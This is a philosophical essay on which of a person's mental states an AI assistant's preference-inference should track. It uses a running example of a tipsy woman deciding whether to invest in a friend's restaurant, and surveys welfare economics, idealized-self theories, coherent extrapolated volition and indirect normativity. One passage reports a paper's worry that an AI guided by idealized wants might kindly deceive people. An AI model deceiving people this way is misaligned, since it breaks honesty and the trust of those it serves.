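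The defender's better reply is that a rough comparison may be enough. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) develops a theory for cases in which we can compare some states of well-being but not others, and shows that even weak assumptions can rule out many options. In Nora's case, let a tipsy point be worth $k$ rested points, and assume that stressed and rested points are equal. The average is $-2.1 + 0.8k$, which is positive only if $k$ is above about 2.6. Anyone confident that a tipsy point is worth less than 2.6 rested points can recommend the bank without knowing the exact rate. If the original tipsy score were 20, the threshold would be 1.05, and a rough comparison would no longer settle the choice.

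Naik and Reck also consider a planner who is too uncertain to assign weights at all and might choose the option whose worst score across the frames is highest. This rule needs no weights, but it still needs a common scale. If keeping the money scores 0 in every state, investing scores −1, −4 and +8. Its worst score is −4, so the planner keeps the money. If instead investing scores 0 in every state, keeping the money scores +1, +4 and −8, so the planner invests. The two versions describe the same preferences in each state and differ only in where they put the zero. Choosing the option preferred in the most states would avoid comparing scores across states, but it would also ignore how strong the preferences are.

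### A ranking only where all the choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel do without intensities altogether. In their framework, a choice situation is a pair $(X, d)$. $X$ is the set of options open to the person, given the information she has, and $d$ is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the circumstances that may affect her choice but that an outsider would ignore when judging how good the options are for her. Examples are the order in which a form lists the options and the time at which she decides. Let $C(X,d)$ be what she would choose, and let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of situations from which we are willing to take guidance. Then $x$ is *unambiguously chosen* over $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if

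$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every } (X,d) \in \mathcal{G} \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available.}$$

To apply this to Nora, we have to treat her drinking as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest a test, which is to imagine somebody else making the choice for her. Conditions that would change with the chooser are ancillary, while those that would stay the same, such as the colour of a car, belong to the option. Nora's share in the restaurant would last for years, and the wine affects only her choosing. If she were deciding whether to go dancing at midnight, being tipsy would be part of what the evening was like. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the option in this way, describing each option as what the person would eat in each state of hunger, and they allow moods to be handled similarly. They accept that different analysts may draw the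 line in different places.

If Nora's drinking is an ancillary condition and $\mathcal{G}$ includes her choices in all three waking states, neither investing ($I$) nor keeping the money ($K$) ranks above the other, because she chooses differently when tipsy. But if she would never bet her savings on a horse when she could keep or invest them, both of those options rank above the bet. Bernheim and Rangel prove that $P^*$ has no cycles, such as $x$ above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$, and that it makes the most distinctions of any criterion that never overrules a choice in $\mathcal{G}$.

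When we remove the tipsy situation from $\mathcal{G}$, Nora never chooses to invest, so $K\,P^*\,I$ and the assistant should leave the money where it is. If we removed the rested and stressed situations instead, we would get $I\,P^*\,K$. The verdict therefore depends on which situations we remove. The definition ignores how much time she spends in each state, so being tipsy for one minute a year would block the verdict just as being tipsy for a tenth of her waking life would.

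Bernheim and Rangel exclude a situation mainly when the person misunderstands what her options are or what they lead to. She may overlook some options, forget relevant facts, predict the consequences badly, or have learned too slowly from experience. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Their choice doesn't show that they prefer to be hit by a car. Evidence from psychology or neuroscience can help identify such cases, but it can only disqualify choices, and the verdict must still be based on the choices that remain. Without hard evidence, Bernheim and Rangel would mark a situation as provisionally suspect and check whether leaving it out changes the verdict.

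On this criterion, Nora's drinking is not enough to discount her choice. The assistant could ask her what would happen to her savings if the restaurant closed, and whether she could still pay her rent. If she gets this wrong, her choice is suspect. If she gets it right and still wants to invest, the criterion gives no reason to discard her choice, even though she is in an unusual state. Her regrets in the morning count against the choice if she says she had forgotten about the rent, but not if she says only that she feels differently now.

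Bernheim and Rangel argue that Nora can't settle which of her choices should count by choosing among them, because that choice is also made in some state at some time. If she says at breakfast that her savings are off limits after dark, we learn how much weight rested Nora wants to give tipsy Nora's wishes. Tipsy Nora may disagree, and deciding which of them should prevail would take yet another choice, with no natural place to stop.

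They also discuss a *preponderance* criterion, which comes closest to the typical-state view. Under this criterion, if someone ordinarily chooses $x$ over $y$ and rarely does the reverse, we ignore the exceptions. They raise two problems. First, occasions can be counted in many ways. Nora is rested more often than she is tipsy, but her friend may only ask for money in a bar. If we count only the occasions on which she faces this decision, the tipsy state would then be the typical one. Second, a rare condition may be unusually good for making decisions. For instance, a person may normally misunderstand her options and grasp them only when someone presents them in a particular way.

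If the wine has confused Nora, there is a good argument for discarding what she says at 11 pm. But that argument depends on how well she understands her options, so it would apply equally if she were drunk most of the time.

### Replies to Bernheim and Rangel

The most common complaint about $P^*$ is that it gives no ranking when choices conflict, even though such conflicts are the reason for wanting a theory of this kind. Naik and Reck's weighted sums are meant to provide one in those cases. Unlike Bernheim and Rangel, they assume that there is a fact about what the person should choose, and that her choices reveal it in at least one frame.

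Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, object that researchers usually observe each person in only one frame, so they cannot tell who would choose consistently. They show how to estimate what consistent choosers prefer from data on many people. Suppose that 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck assume that making an option the default never causes anyone to reject it. The 40% who opt in have gone against the default, so they represent people who would share their data under either policy. Similarly, the 35% who opt out represent people who would refuse under either. The remaining 25% go along with whatever the default is. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 53% (40 out of 75) prefer to share.

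For the other 25%, Goldin and Reck propose estimating preferences from similar people who choose consistently. Nora is like those 25%, since her choice depends on her state. An assistant could look for people of her age, income and habits who would make the same decision drunk or sober, and assume that she shares their preference. But the answer would come from strangers, and Nora might not recognise it as hers. People who waver may also have different preferences from people who don't. In a study of enrolment in a company pension plan, Goldin and Reck found that employees' sensitivity to the default was related to whether they preferred to join.

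Agreement between states can mislead as well. Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose consistently choose what they prefer, but acknowledge that this fails for someone who makes the same mistake in every frame. Naik and Reck report a related criticism of $P^*$ by the economist Yusufcan Masatlioglu and colleagues. A person might always choose $x$ when $y$ is available only because she never notices $y$. If Nora has never thought of lending her friend a small sum, she will pass over the loan in every state, and we will learn little from that agreement about whether lending the money would suit her.

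Bernheim revised the theory in 2016. He separates *direct* judgements, about things a person cares about for their own sake, from *indirect* judgements, about means to those things. In his example, a woman likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, and has to choose between two closed boxes of fruit. She picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas, but it contains pears and the other box contains apples. Her judgement about the boxes is mistaken, but her taste in fruit is not. Bernheim argues that behavioural economists have only shown mistakes in indirect judgements.

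He also doubts that people have a complete set of preferences, as theories with an inner rational agent suppose. He thinks a person weighs the different parts of her experience only when she has to choose or answer a question, and the weights can vary with what is on her mind. If tipsy Nora knows the risks and gives her friendship more weight than usual, Bernheim's theory provides no reason to correct her towards her usual weights, and it implies that her values do not rank the two options. He treats prices in the same way. If the most someone would pay for an object varies from 3 to 5 dollars with her circumstances, and those circumstances give no reason to distrust her, then the theory implies only that the object is worth between 3 and 5 dollars to her.

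The assistant still has to do something with the money, as a defender of the typical state can reply. But it could follow a default such as "don't make irreversible transfers" without deciding which of Nora's states defines her values.

### When the usual state is an illness

Nora's usual state is a fairly good one. The typical-state view is harder to accept for people who are unwell most of the time.

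A man might spend most of ten years depressed, turning down invitations and wanting people to leave him alone. If his most frequent state defines his values, then a treatment that restored his taste for company would make him value something that is worthless by his own standards. A defender of this view can reply that he may want the treatment even at his lowest, in which case the values he holds in his usual state include getting out of it. This is a good reply for the many depressed people who want to get better, but it doesn't help with someone whose depression has persuaded him that nothing could work.

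Defining the typical state as healthy functioning gives the right answer about treatment, but it can go wrong on smaller decisions. If the man would be miserable at a party tonight, we shouldn't send him just because he would enjoy it when well. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar problem with paralysing anxiety attacks, which affect both how people feel and how well they decide. They say we should try to predict what someone with intact decision-making would choose if he had the same abnormal feelings, rather than simply substitute the choices of a person with normal feelings. Applying this to depression, we would respect the man's refusal of the party, because it reflects how the evening would feel to him, but not his refusal of treatment if it rested on a distorted prediction.

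Chronic pain favours defining a person's typical state as her most frequent one, rather than as normal functioning. Suppose a woman has had severe back pain for fifteen years. She wants a ground-floor flat and quiet evenings, but on her few good days she dreams of a house in the mountains. It is sensible to follow the preferences she has most often, whereas following those she would have in normal health might leave her in a home with many stairs. Defenders of normal functioning can reply that they mean the functioning of her judgement, which may be excellent despite her bad back. They could also treat pain as Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger, and describe the options as "stairs while in pain" and "stairs while free of pain". She might then rank these options the same way on good days and bad ones, which would remove much of the conflict between her states.

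An addicted person's usual state may be craving or intoxication. If someone drinks through most of his waking hours, going by either his most frequent state or a time-weighted average would probably favour the next drink. Money is also a poor common scale in his case because, as Naik and Reck note, a person in an "addicted" frame may spend any extra money on something that harms him. Bernheim and Rangel argue, citing neuroscience, that repeated use damages the brain's system for predicting rewards, which then misfires around cues associated with the drug. They would rely on the choices a person makes away from those cues, such as commitments made in advance. Such moments may be rare for a heavy drinker, so their argument supports trusting an untypical state.

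The defender of the typical state can appeal instead to what the drinker wants in every state. He may wish he could stop drinking whether he is drunk, craving or sober, and there is a strong case for counting such a steady preference among his values. If he has no such wish, the defender has to accept that drinking is what he values, or find a reason to discount the states he is in for most of his life.

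In some people with bipolar disorder, no mood predominates. Take a man who is depressed for 40% of his waking time, manic for 20%, and in an even mood for the remaining 40%. He is wondering whether to sell his house and start a business. He favours it by 10 points when manic, and opposes it by 2 in an even mood and by 3 when depressed. Depression and the even mood tie as his most frequent state. His average is

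$$0.2(10) + 0.4(-2) + 0.4(-3) = 0,$$

which makes him indifferent to selling his house, although he is never indifferent to it in any of his moods.

A defender of the typical state will probably choose his even mood, because that is how he is when he is well. There is a good case for this, since in an even mood he may be able to remember both extremes and allow for them, while mania can make the risks hard to see. But this case again depends on how well he judges in that mood, and it would be just as strong if he were in it for only a tenth of the year. A defender who wants to rely on typicality alone can use the preferences he keeps in every mood, such as wanting his children to be safe. Those may be enough to rule out the worst plans, but not to settle whether he should sell.

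### Rare insights and the choice of period

A person can also be glad to have been in a rare state of mind. Suppose a lawyer spends a night at her father's bedside as he dies, and realizes that she would rather teach than become a partner in her firm. She is in that state of mind only once in her life. A rule that ignores exceptions would treat what she realized as noise, and an average over her waking hours would give it almost no weight. Strong feeling is no reason to dismiss it either. *Recognising the importance of preference change* cites evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones.

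The defender can reply that if she comes to treasure the insight, it will shape her ordinary days, and her typical state will then favour teaching. That seems right about people who do change their lives. But the rule counts the insight only after it has become ordinary, so an assistant that followed the rule on the night itself would advise her to forget about teaching. She may also treasure the memory for decades and still want the partnership. Her typical state then contains both a preference for the partnership and a meta-preference for being guided by that night. *Recognising the importance of preference change* warns that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, but gives no rule for weighing them.

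Finally, a defender has to say over what period a state must be usual. During a week's holiday, Nora might be rested for 70% of her waking time and tipsy for 30%. Her average for that week is $0.7(-1) + 0.3(8) = +1.7$, which favours the restaurant, although rested is still her most frequent state. Over the year her average is −1.3. A lifetime average would include her adolescence, and *Constructive Alignment* reviews research which found that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers. It would also include her old age, which she has not reached, so the assistant would have to predict her typical state rather than observe it.

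The most reasonable reply is to match the period to the decision. A week may be long enough for choosing a holiday dinner, while a ten-year investment calls for Nora's usual preferences over about ten years. But if those are the next ten years, the decision can affect which state is typical. Suppose that, as part-owner of a restaurant, she would spend more evenings there, and would be rested for 30% of her waking time, stressed for 40% and tipsy for 30%. If her scores stayed the same, her average would be $-0.3 - 1.6 + 2.4 = +0.5$. Her typical preferences would then favor investing if she had invested, and keeping the money if she had kept it.

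The defender could define the typical state by the past ten years, which tonight's decision cannot change. That works for Nora, whose habits are settled, but it works badly for someone who stopped drinking three months ago after nine years of heavy drinking, because his typical state over those ten years is still drunk.

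## The calm, informed and reflective self as the reference

A man who stopped drinking three months ago probably doesn't want nine drunken years to define his values, and he would say that he judges better sober. People reason similarly when they discount a plan that someone made during a manic episode. On the idealized-self view, good conditions for judging are what give a state its authority. If $\mathcal{I}(s)$ is the state that idealization produces from a person's actual state $s$, then

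$$x \succ^* y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x \succ_{\mathcal{I}(s)} y.$$

To apply the formula, we must specify what $\mathcal{I}$ changes about the person. Most proposals combine some of four improvements: the idealized person is calm, is better informed, has reflected for longer, and has more of the traits that the actual person wishes she had.

### What each improvement changes

Calming someone removes emotions he feels only at the moment of choosing. Suppose a man reads a cold email from his brother at midnight and resolves never to speak to him again. If anger made him see an insult in an innocent sentence, calming down corrects that belief, and he can go back to pursuing what he wanted all along. But if he understood the email correctly and wanted to hurt his brother that night, calming down removes that desire.

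*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The taster cleanses her palate between flavours, is equally hungry for each, and varies the order so that traces of toothpaste do not always spoil the same one. Calm is supposed to remove similar distortions from larger decisions. Grief at a deathbed is temporary, like the taste of toothpaste, but it may let a person see how much someone mattered. A theory that requires calm therefore has to separate emotions that distort judgment from emotions that inform it, and it cannot do so by how long they last.

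Being informed about an option can mean having true beliefs about it or being acquainted with what it is like. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. If her end is a happy marriage, a true belief is enough to show her that she has chosen the wrong means. His other case is a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. He could read everything in print about pineapples and still not want one, because he isn't acquainted with the taste. A theory that requires vivid acquaintance with every option is far more demanding than one that requires true beliefs, and philosophers dispute whether anyone could have that much acquaintance at once. Acquaintance can also give a person new ends, although one could say that this person's end was always to eat things he enjoys.

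Reflection includes time, argument and consistency. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, he would see a simpler way, using three ropes and a teddy bear. The extra time improves his plan but doesn't change his goal. Argument can change the goal itself. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, someone wants revenge on the Capulets until a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations persuades him to drop it.

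Making a person's preferences consistent is harder. Arbital's example is a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An idealized version of him could not keep all three preferences, but nothing in them shows which one to give up. Arbital suggests finding out which topping he would pick if offered all three at once, or what he would ask for after someone had explained to him that his preferences were circular.

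The last improvement uses a person's wishes about her own character. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but he is rationalizing his hatred of Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as something Fred wants on reflection. The method rejects one of Fred's ends because of a meta-preference he already has. If Fred were content to hate, the method would have no such meta-preference to use.

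The narrowest idealization gives a person only true beliefs and sound reasoning about means. Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that someone can have both and still pursue any end, including harm to himself or others. For example, a poisoner who learned more chemistry could use it to poison people more effectively. Facts sometimes change what people care about, as when someone visits a slaughterhouse and gives up meat, but another visitor could see the same things and keep eating meat without making any mistake about the facts or about how to get what he wants.

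### From competent judges to an adviser

The modern versions descend from a test for ranking pleasures in Mill's *Utilitarianism*. Under this test, the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people with experience of both prefer, regardless of any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these people disagree, a majority of them decides.

Mill has to explain why people who know the higher pleasures often choose lower ones. He says that some take the nearer good out of weakness, knowing it is worth less, and that others have lost the capacity for higher pleasures through lack of use. He doubts that anyone equally open to both has ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower". His test therefore already requires calm and information, but it also lets him disqualify anyone who prefers the lower pleasure. The test also relies on other people as judges. To apply it to Nora,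 we would have to ask people who have lived both with secure savings and with a share in a friend's restaurant. They might know a lot about restaurants, but it would be odd to call the majority's preference hers.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) makes the judge a version of the person herself. He considers defining her good as what she would desire now if she had a "perfect forecast" of where each course of action led and felt the results in imagination. He prefers a stronger definition, that her good is what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason and only her own existence were at stake. He thinks a rational person cares equally about all parts of her life, so her feelings a year from now should matter to her as much as her feelings in the next minute, if she could predict them equally well.

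In the quasi-hyperbolic discounting formula, equal concern means setting both $\beta$ and $\delta$ to 1. In the snack example, the healthy option is then worth $25 + 200 = 225$ and the unhealthy one $100 + 100 = 200$, whether the person decides in advance or with the chocolate in front of her, so her preference no longer reverses. It is debatable whether this corrects a mistake. Someone who knows exactly how she will feel next year and cares more about this afternoon has no false beliefs, so a forecast alone would not change her mind.

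Sobel counts Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the later philosophers who developed or endorsed full-information accounts. In the 1970s, Brandt proposed a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the times when they would affect her desires, and her rational desires are those that survive. If Nora dreads losing money because her family could not pay the rent when she was a child, facing the facts of her present income often enough might extinguish the dread. Brandt wanted the procedure to be free of value judgements, so nobody corrects her during it, and if the dread survives, it counts as rational.

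Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life. He held that a person's good is determined by the plan she would choose after careful reflection, knowing the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry out each plan. He allowed that a sensible person stops reflecting when further thought is no longer worth the effort. He also accepted the awkward result that if a man's only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and he would still choose this after reflecting, then counting grass is what is good for him. Gabriel uses a similar case to explain a rival conception of rationality, found in Kant and Derek Parfit, on which some ends are not worth choosing however carefully a person has reflected. Gabriel does not think an AI can rely on that conception, because its supporters agree too little about which ends are worth choosing.

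In the 1980s, Railton changed what we ask the idealized self. On his account, a person's good depends on what her idealized self would want her *actual* self to want. In one of his examples, a traveller who feels ill longs for milk. He doesn't know he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

The difference matters because the idealized self doesn't have the problems the actual person has to deal with. Idealized Nora already knows what is in the restaurant's accounts, so she has no reason to read them. If the assistant gave actual Nora only what idealized Nora wanted for herself, it would never show actual Nora the accounts. But idealized Nora would probably advise her actual self to read them before sending any money. Idealized Nora also doesn't need a rule against moving money late at night, but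 she might recommend one to her actual self, who drinks wine and can send money from her phone.

Michael Smith gave a general form to this thought in the 1990s. One could treat the idealized self as an example to copy or as an adviser, and Smith argued for the adviser. His illustration is a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to smash the racquet into his opponent's face. If he were fully rational, he would be calm enough to walk over and shake hands. But the actual player might lash out if he got that close, so his rational self would want him to keep his distance. On this *advice model*, the definition becomes

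$$x \succ^* y \quad \text{if and only if the idealized self prefers that the actual person get } x \text{ rather than } y.$$

The adviser takes account of what the actual person knows, feels and is likely to do, but does not share her confusion.

Smith and Railton differ over how personal the advice is. Railton lets idealized people keep different ends, so two of them could give conflicting advice about the same situation. Smith held that fully rational people would converge, so idealized Nora would agree with everyone else's idealized self about what someone in her position should do. Convergence would make the advice look more like a discovery about what matters, but it would also make it less obvious why we should call the result *Nora's* values.

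### Fred and the two boxes

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommended theories of ideal preference as a basis for the ethics of very advanced AI, because human values are complex and hard to specify. Yudkowsky had already worked out such a proposal, which begins with one person but concerns what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity as a whole.

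In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is for A and his *volition* is for B. Giving him A would disappoint him, and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Knowing Fred's volition still doesn't settle how to help him. The possibilities Yudkowsky lists include telling Fred where the diamond is, handing him box B, secretly moving the diamond into box A, and letting him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

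Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would want after certain improvements. Arbital lists three: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more *reflectivity*, which means greater self-knowledge and to some extent greater self-control. In its example of self-knowledge, a man believes he campaigns against green shoes out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them, and would change his mind. Self-control is more contentious, because someone has to say which part of the person should control the others.

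Yudkowsky also describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be a poor guide:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. Fred would agree at once about box B. Giving up the murder of Steve is a medium distance away, and some results would be incomprehensible to him.
- *Spread* is unpredictability. Idealized Fred might want different things depending on chance events, or on facts that nobody can compute.
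- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if he got one and would complain if he didn't.

Yudkowsky thinks that friends should extrapolate only short distances, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that. A far more powerful AI would need other precautions. Yudkowsky would give a distant or uncertain extrapolation more power to prevent things than to bring them about. An 80% chance that our incomprehensible future selves would treasure cheesecake might be a reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to fill our lives with them. If the same asymmetry applies to one person, a guess about idealized Nora could justify delaying her transfer at a much lower level of confidence than it would take to justify investing money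 she had not mentioned.

Extrapolation does not completely remove the need to choose an actual state of mind, because it has to start from one. A page on LessWrong, an online forum, treats extrapolated volition as a theory of what "right" means. On this theory, if I took a pill that made me want to kill people, killing would not become right, because by "right" I mean the result of extrapolating the mind I have now. That is a good answer for someone who has not taken the pill. But the page defines the result for each person at a particular moment, so for someone who has already taken the pill, the extrapolation would start from a murderous mind. Similarly, for Nora at 11 pm, it would start from her mind after she has drunk the wine.

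The idealized self may also want things that an AI's designers would rather rule out. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) gives deception as an example. An AI guided by idealized wants would deceive people if it concluded that their idealized selves approved of some kindly deception. The paper would forbid this whatever anyone's extrapolated volition turned out to be, which means giving up the idea that what people want, even when idealized, determines everything an AI should do.

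### Centuries to think

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to turn the idea into a goal precise enough for an AI to pursue. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying how to find out what is valuable, instead of writing down what is valuable. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes it, the first step is to make a mathematical model of one human brain, and the second is to specify an environment in which the modeled brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The utility function $U$, which gives every possible world a number, is whatever the modeled brain comes up with.

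Nobody could run this procedure, but the definition does not require anyone to. The number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$ is also easy to define and very hard to compute exactly, but a capable reasoner can estimate it. An AI would similarly estimate $U$ from what it knows about the person.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, from Christiano's blog, takes $U(w)$ to be how good he would judge the world $w$ to be after an idealized process of reflection. He would then like an AI to choose the action $a$ with the highest expected value,

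$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(w) \mid \text{do}(a)\big].$$

He also suggests a second function, $U'(a)$, which is how good he would judge the *action* to be after reflecting. A possible world is enormous, and he might have to think about one for so long that he became a very different person. An action is easier to evaluate. The reflecting person would have to understand what each action leads to, but only as well as the AI does, since the AI can't act on consequences it can't anticipate.

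An assistant can act on its estimates of what a person's idealized self would favour, even though no one can observe that self. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Nora, after reflecting, would favour investing by 2 points, and a 40% chance that she would oppose it by 4. The expected score for investing is $0.6(2) + 0.4(-4) = -0.4$, so the assistant should leave the money where it is, even though she would probably favour investing. If it could ask her a question that would reveal which view she would hold, asking might be better than either investing or leaving the money alone.

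Christiano claimed only that the 2012 definition was, as far as he knew, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. One reason for caution is that no one has ever spent centuries thinking in an artificial environment, as a simulated person might, so we have no evidence about how that would affect a person's judgement.

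### Informed preferences among the alternatives

Gabriel arrives at the idealized self by examining the problems with simpler targets. An AI that follows *instructions* literally can repeat the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. An AI that follows *intentions* avoids this, but people can intend foolish or harmful things. *Revealed preferences* give the AI observable evidence, but only about the choices people actually face, so it learns little about what a person would want in an emergency. Revealed preferences also include malicious ones, such as wanting to see someone else fail.

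*Informed preferences* remove many of the errors that come from ignorance and bad reasoning, and Gabriel suggests that they may be closer to what people authentically want. But the AI can then no longer work from observation alone, because its designer has to apply a corrective filter to what people do. Informed people can still have harmful ends, so Gabriel thinks the AI's actions may need further limits. He then considers a person's *interests* and finally *values*, meaning what the AI morally ought to do as an individual or society defines it. He favours values, partly because moral principles can combine some user direction with fixed constraints. His list gives reasons to prefer the idealized self to the targets before it, but he does not defend it as the whole target.

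### Nora after reading the accounts

Rested Nora's score of −1 might be the sum of +5 for loyalty to her friend and −6 for the risk to her savings. Suppose the accounts show that the restaurant is in slightly better shape than she feared, so the risk now counts for −5. Her score becomes $5 - 5 = 0$, which means that correcting her view of the risk has left her undecided.

That zero could mean that the options are exactly equal for her, or that she has not found a way to weigh her friend against her security. If they are equal, a small bonus from the bank for keeping her savings there should make her choose the bank. If she would hesitate just as much with the bonus, the second explanation is right, and better financial records won't help her decide how to weigh the two.

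The starting state matters here as well. If the good news is worth one point in every state, informed stressed Nora scores −3 and informed tipsy Nora scores +9. A defender of full information could reply that vivid knowledge would do more than add a point. If tipsy Nora could feel what it is like to be short of money on a wet Tuesday in November, her judgment might sober up, and all her states might lead to the same idealized self. Nobody knows whether they would. If they don't, the definition needs calm to specify which Nora receives the information.

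| Improvement | What it might correct about means | What it might change about ends |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | She remembers that she could lose the money | The friendship no longer outweighs everything else |
| Information | She learns that the business is sounder than she feared | Little, unless a week in the kitchen gives her a taste for the trade |
| Reflection | She thinks of offering a small loan | She may decide that loyalty does not require money |
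| Endorsed traits | If she wants to be more patient, she checks the terms of the deal | She moves towards investing if she wants to be bolder, and away from it if she wants to be harder to persuade |

Her idealized ranking therefore depends on how she reflects and on who she wants to be. It also depends on whether the theory is about her values or only her own good. Mill sets aside feelings of moral obligation, and Sidgwick considers only the person's own existence. Sobel notes that theories of well-being usually count only some of a person's informed desires, since otherwise nobody could knowingly sacrifice herself for someone else. If we removed Nora's loyalty on those grounds, her informed score would be −5, clearly favoring the bank. An assistant that serves her values has no such reason to remove it, because she cares about her friend.

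### What the view gains

The main advantage of the idealized-self view is that it explains how a person's preferences can be mistaken. On the current-state view, tipsy Nora cannot be wrong to care more about the restaurant than about her security. On the typical-state view, she can be wrong only when she departs from what is usual for her, so she could not be wrong for most of her life. On the idealized-self view, her preference is mistaken whenever her idealized self would disagree with it, however long she has held it. We can then say that a person who grew up with few chances and learned to want very little may be mistaken in wanting so little.

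The view also distinguishes kinds of mistake. If Nora would change her mind after seeing the accounts, she is mistaken about the facts, and the assistant can send her the accounts. If she would change her mind only when sober, sending them will not help, but waiting until morning might. If she would change her mind only after becoming the person she hopes to be in ten years, the assistant can do very little tonight.

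The view covers sleep and anaesthesia, since we can ask what a person would want under better conditions whatever state she is in. A surgical patient's calm and informed self would want the operation to continue. The advice model also helps with cases that count against treating health as the standard. The depressed man's idealized self might love parties, but he would know how miserable tonight's party would make the actual man, and could advise him to stay at home and accept treatment. When a woman is in labour, a self who is not in pain might advise her to have the epidural, as long as that self knows vividly how bad the pain is. What she learns in labour then counts as evidence, so her calmer plan is not automatically the one to follow. The view can still fail to give an answer where the extrapolation has a large spread, because there may be no single thing the person would want.

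Defenders of this view can argue that a person would recognise herself in the reflective self because it starts from her own desires and, in Yudkowsky's version, from her own wishes about which of them should count. Nora would probably recognise herself in someone who had read the accounts. She might not recognise a Nora who had thought for three hundred years, and critics doubt that such a person would still be her.

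The versions differ widely in how neutral they are. Supplying true beliefs requires few judgements about how Nora ought to live. Deciding which emotions are distortions requires more, and some philosophers doubt that there is any reason to idealize unless one already has a view about what is good. Christiano's definition replaces the list of good conditions with a room and a very long time to think, but someone still has to decide what the room contains.

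## Whether the idealized self is still the person

Suppose the assistant could work out what Nora would want after three hundred years of reflection, and the answer was that she would spend her savings on something that strikes her tonight as pointless. Nora could reply that these are somebody else's wishes. Her reply relies on three premises:

1. Something is among Nora's values only if it is suitably connected to what Nora herself cares about.
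2. Idealization makes a person very different from who she is now.
3. The preferences of someone very different from Nora are not suitably connected to what Nora cares about.
4. So the preferences of Nora's idealized self are not Nora's values.

This is the *alienation objection*. Its conclusion follows from its premises, so a defender of the idealized self has to reject a premise or show that one is false for some kinds of idealization.

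### What makes a value someone's own

Defenders of the idealized self mostly accept the first premise. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating". Rosati (1995) adopts a similar requirement in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* and argues that theories like Railton's fail it. The two sides disagree about which connections are suitable.

On the strictest reading, Nora must already have the preference. Sobel argued in 2009 that this demands too much. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream has no desire for it, but if she would love it, it suits her, and she need not feel alienated from it merely because she hasn't tasted it. Visitors to a strange town ask the locals where to eat without worrying that the desires they form on hearing the answer will seem foreign to them. Sobel also thinks that a desire based on a false picture of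 something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it really is, so correcting the picture brings us closer to what the person wants.

This is convincing for ice cream, because Nora already loves sweet things, and tasting it gives her one more to love and changes little else about her. Ten years of running a kitchen might change what she cares about, so we can't assume she would see the new desires as her own.

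In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) argues that no single theory can do justice to both the intuition that a person's good must be able to motivate her and the intuition that better information improves her desires. To illustrate the second, he says he would be less keen to give up philosophy and become a lifeguard if he learned that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008) illustrate the dilemma with Brandt and Railton. Brandt asks how the person herself would respond to the information available in her time, so the resulting desires are recognizably hers but may rest on ignorance. Railton supplies all the relevant facts, but the resulting desires belong to a "Super Me".

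### Whether it has to be the same person

One could defend the third premise by saying that a sufficiently idealized Nora would literally be a different person. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. Neo-Lockean theories require psychological continuity, whereas animalism requires the same living human organism.

Most people seem to use both ideas. Register, in *Does cognitive psychology imply pluralism about the self?*, reviews an experiment in which people read about Jim, who has a brain transplant. They rated whether the recipient was still Jim on a scale from 0 to 9, and the average was 6.6 if his memories survived and 2.0 if they did not. In another study, 72% said that a man called Jerry would feel pain after a procedure had wiped his mind. Yet when researchers asked people directly whether a future person could be them without having any of their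 memories, more than 80% said no. A third team found that people thought they deserved less punishment for past cheating if they felt less connected to the self who had cheated. They expected a future root canal to be just as bad, though, even if they felt little connection to the self who would have it.

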